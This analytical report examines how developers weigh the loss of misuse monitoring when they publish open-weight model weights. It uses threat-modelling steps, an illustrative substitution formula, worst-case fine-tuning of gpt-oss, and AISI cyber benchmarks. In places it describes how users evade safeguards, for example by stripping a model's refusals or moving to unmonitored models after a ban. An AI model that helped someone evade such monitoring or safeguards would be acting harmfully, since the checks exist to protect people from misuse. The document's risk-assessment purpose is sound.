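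None of this proves that a large amount of open-weight misuse is going unrecorded, because recorded cases would be scarce whether such misuse were common but hidden or rare. Criminals may well prefer closed models because they are more capable or easier to use, and the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos studied are some evidence for this.

For deepfakes, the bias can be in the opposite direction. Hawkins and colleagues could count tens of thousands of models because their creators had posted them publicly. An outsider cannot make a similar count for a closed image generator, because only the company running it knows how many people asked for deepfakes and how many got them.

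## How release assessments weigh the loss of observation

Before anyone knows how people will misuse a model, its developer has to decide whether to publish the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to estimate how much harm its monitoring would prevent.

### Where monitoring enters the assessment

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method based on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out how someone might attack a system. The assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

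1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk from open-weight models.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

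The loss of monitoring counts in the third and fourth steps only if the assessor compares publishing the weights with offering the same model as a closed service. The developer's ability to notice misuse and ban accounts is then a defence that publication removes. If the assessor instead compares the world before and after release, this defence does not count, because nobody was monitoring a model that did not yet exist. Kapoor and colleagues allow either baseline, but warn that anyone using the closed service as the baseline must check how well the provider's safeguards work. Misuse reports from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that the safeguards' effectiveness is a real concern.

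Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, covering spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. In six of the seven, the risk analysis was incomplete. They conclude that those studies could not by themselves show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. They think the gaps also explain why the debate was so heated, since researchers who had examined different steps often failed to address one another's arguments.

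### Two judgements from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. For automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had good tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that any attacker had successfully used an open-weight model for it. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Monitoring seemed to offer little extra protection, because the researchers doubted that closed providers could tell attackers from defenders.

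Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of sexual images made without consent to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image models let people train a version on one person, which others could then use without expertise. Some of these models ran on an iPhone. A closed provider can block sexual images of real people without guessing what the user intends, so the loss of moderation matters more here than for vulnerability detection. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, but they supported action against versions adapted for this purpose and against the images themselves.

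The cyber judgement is now out of date. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by August 2026, Z.AI had listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects. Z.AI rated more than 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An attacker with a comparable model could look for flaws in the same way. That October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October", Nathan Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), describing the wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The disclosures do not show how much attackers relied on open-weight models.

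Some of the reasons for the 2024 judgement still apply. Defenders do use these models, sometimes because closed ones refuse to help. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. But the low estimate also depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions need to be checked before they are applied to a new release.

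### A worked estimate

A simple formula shows why people who agree that monitoring is useful can disagree about how much its loss matters. The formula and numbers below are invented for illustration.

Let M be the number of attempted harmful uses of a model. Let d be the share of them that the developer's monitoring would stop in time if the model were closed, and s the share of those stopped in which the user does the same harm with another tool, which is called substitution. Then:

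**Harm attributable to lost monitoring = M × d × (1 − s)**

Suppose M is 1,000 and d is 0.4, so monitoring would stop 400 attempts. If s is 0.9, 360 of those 400 would go ahead with another tool, so publishing the weights would allow 40 additional harmful uses. If s is 0.2, 80 would go ahead with another tool, and publishing the weights would allow 320 additional harmful uses.

Now suppose the monitoring is worse, with d at 0.1 and s at 0.2. The loss is then 80, twice the loss in the first example, even though the monitoring catches a quarter as many attempts. Poor monitoring can therefore be worth more than good monitoring if the people it stops have fewer alternatives.

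The formula assumes that M is the same whether the model is open or closed, which is probably false for some crimes. The offenders described by the Internet Watch Foundation avoid services that might identify them, so they would make fewer attempts on a closed model. The formula also treats all harms as equally severe. If a banned user switches to a weaker tool and does half as much damage, the formula counts the ban as having achieved nothing. Both assumptions can make the loss look smaller than it is.

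The formula leaves out the benefits of openness and its other effects, such as making a model's refusals easier to remove. It also leaves out a release's effect on other companies' monitoring. A hacker banned by Anthropic may turn to the newly published model, which would make Anthropic's ban less useful.

Nobody has good figures for d or s. Because s also depends on the person, the first of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, naming who would do the harm, affects all the later steps. The people behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had staff and apparently other models, and they went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. A lone novice may not know where to look for an alternative.

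### Testing for substitutes

Developers can't easily observe what a banned user does next, but they can test whether a comparable tool is available. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with the model. Because an attacker could remove the model's refusals, they tested versions that OpenAI had modified to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

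Because OpenAI could do so little after release, it gave more weight than in its previous releases to what the model would add to existing technology. It compared the model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on challenges to break into small test programs. On longer simulated attacks, every model failed completely unless it received hints.

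Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already possible. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They had not modified the rival open-weight models as they had gpt-oss, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added beyond what those models could do.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but it doesn't account for the misuse those safeguards prevent. An open-weight model that only equals o3 could still add risk, because OpenAI can ban people from o3. The other open-weight models are a better comparison for assessing the loss of monitoring, since a banned user could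 switch to them without OpenAI seeing it.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gpt-oss results are now mostly of historical interest because models have improved so much. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published more recent figures for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

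The shorter end of that range comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. On these, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. The longer end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a small corporate network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

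AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A ban from the best closed models can deny someone a given level of skill for about the same length of time, because after that an open-weight model can do much the same work. If an attack needs only skills that open-weight models already have, a ban may not delay it at all. Price is unlikely to discourage switching. AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, a closed model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight.

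AISI next tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the models by their test results and does not give the gap in months. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so for about half of the 41 flaws.

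Later figures do not suggest that the gap has closed. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI and AISI measure the gap differently, so this figure doesn't mean it has grown since July. Closed models have also improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

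For most criminals, though, these comparisons probably exaggerate the advantage of closed models. AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' cyber safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is six months behind than from a more capable closed model that blocks the request.

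### Small additions that accumulate

If similar open-weight models already exist, releasing one more may add little risk. A blocked user could have switched to another model, so withholding the new one would deprive legitimate users of it and protect few people. This argument is good when the models really are similar, and Tse and colleagues accept it for releases that only reproduce what is already cheap and easy to get.

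Similarity is difficult to judge, however, even with good data. Z.AI's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Claude Fable 5 scored 78. GLM-5.3 added nothing new compared with the closed frontier, but it was a large improvement over Kimi K3, whose weights had been public for only weeks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

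A new model can also change what people do even if they already have alternatives. Uploads of new deepfake models to Civitai jumped when Flux came out, even though other open-weight image models were available. Some of the people who made these deepfake models may have switched from an older model, so the jump does not measure additional harm. It is still a reason to doubt that a new release makes no difference.

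The International AI Safety Report 2026 replies more broadly that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues repeat this point. Wallace and colleagues, writing about gpt-oss, similarly wanted developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, in case a series of modest releases gradually made dangerous capabilities public.

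In the worked estimate, with d at 0.4 and s at 0.2, 680 of the 1,000 attempted harmful uses go ahead if the model stays closed, including 80 with other tools. If other developers then publish comparable models and s rises to 0.9, 960 go ahead. The next developer can correctly say that publishing its own weights would add only 40 harmful uses, down from 320. But that figure fell because the earlier releases made monitoring less effective, and the public is worse off than before those releases.

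This reply shows that judging each release against the one before is a poor way to decide how much risk to accept overall. Someone also has to compare today's open-weight models with those of a year or two ago, and no single developer has much reason to do that. The reply does not prove that the next developer should keep its model closed. If the alternatives are already public, one company keeping its model closed would still prevent only 40 harmful uses in this example, and would also prevent whatever good the model could do.

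### Thresholds and staged release

Governments have been slow to turn these concerns into rules. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the US Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published its findings in 2024. The *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites that report and AISI's work as recognising that restricting the release of the most advanced models is one of the strongest safeguards. It adds that governments have no clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict release.

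Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models in July 2025, six months after President Trump rescinded Biden's order. By August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering some, according to Axios. The EU's voluntary code of practice addresses the loss of observation more directly by encouraging developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on their models.

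Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with several levels of access between open and closed. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 takes a similar approach and explains in more detail how to decide. Tse and colleagues argue that a closed developer can tolerate a more capable model because it can still monitor users and ban some of them, so an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They leave how much lower to an overall judgement, which also considers who could misuse the model, where people will run it, and how well society could cope.

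The framework then sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, provided its likely modified versions are also acceptable. A yellow model should be released with restrictions or in stages, and a red one should stay unpublished while the developer reassesses it. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer has to rely on others to limit the damage.

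Lower thresholds are a sensible response to the loss of monitoring, but the framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That could be a mistake when the frontier is moving fast, because an open-weight model may be much less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra and still be able to attack a weakly defended company. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

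The framework's example of staged release is GLM-5.3. When Z.AI announced the model in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Selected security partners tested the model first in controlled settings, and Z.AI worked on its safeguards. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote the framework together, so neither is a neutral judge of how well the staged release worked.

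The two-week delay let Z.AI look for problems while it could still change its mind, and gave its partners a head start on repairing vulnerable software. But many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a security update, and the delay is short compared with the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary controls with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and can keep that requirement indefinitely.

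The safeguards that Z.AI added during the delay also could not replace monitoring after release. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month and listed 40 derivatives.
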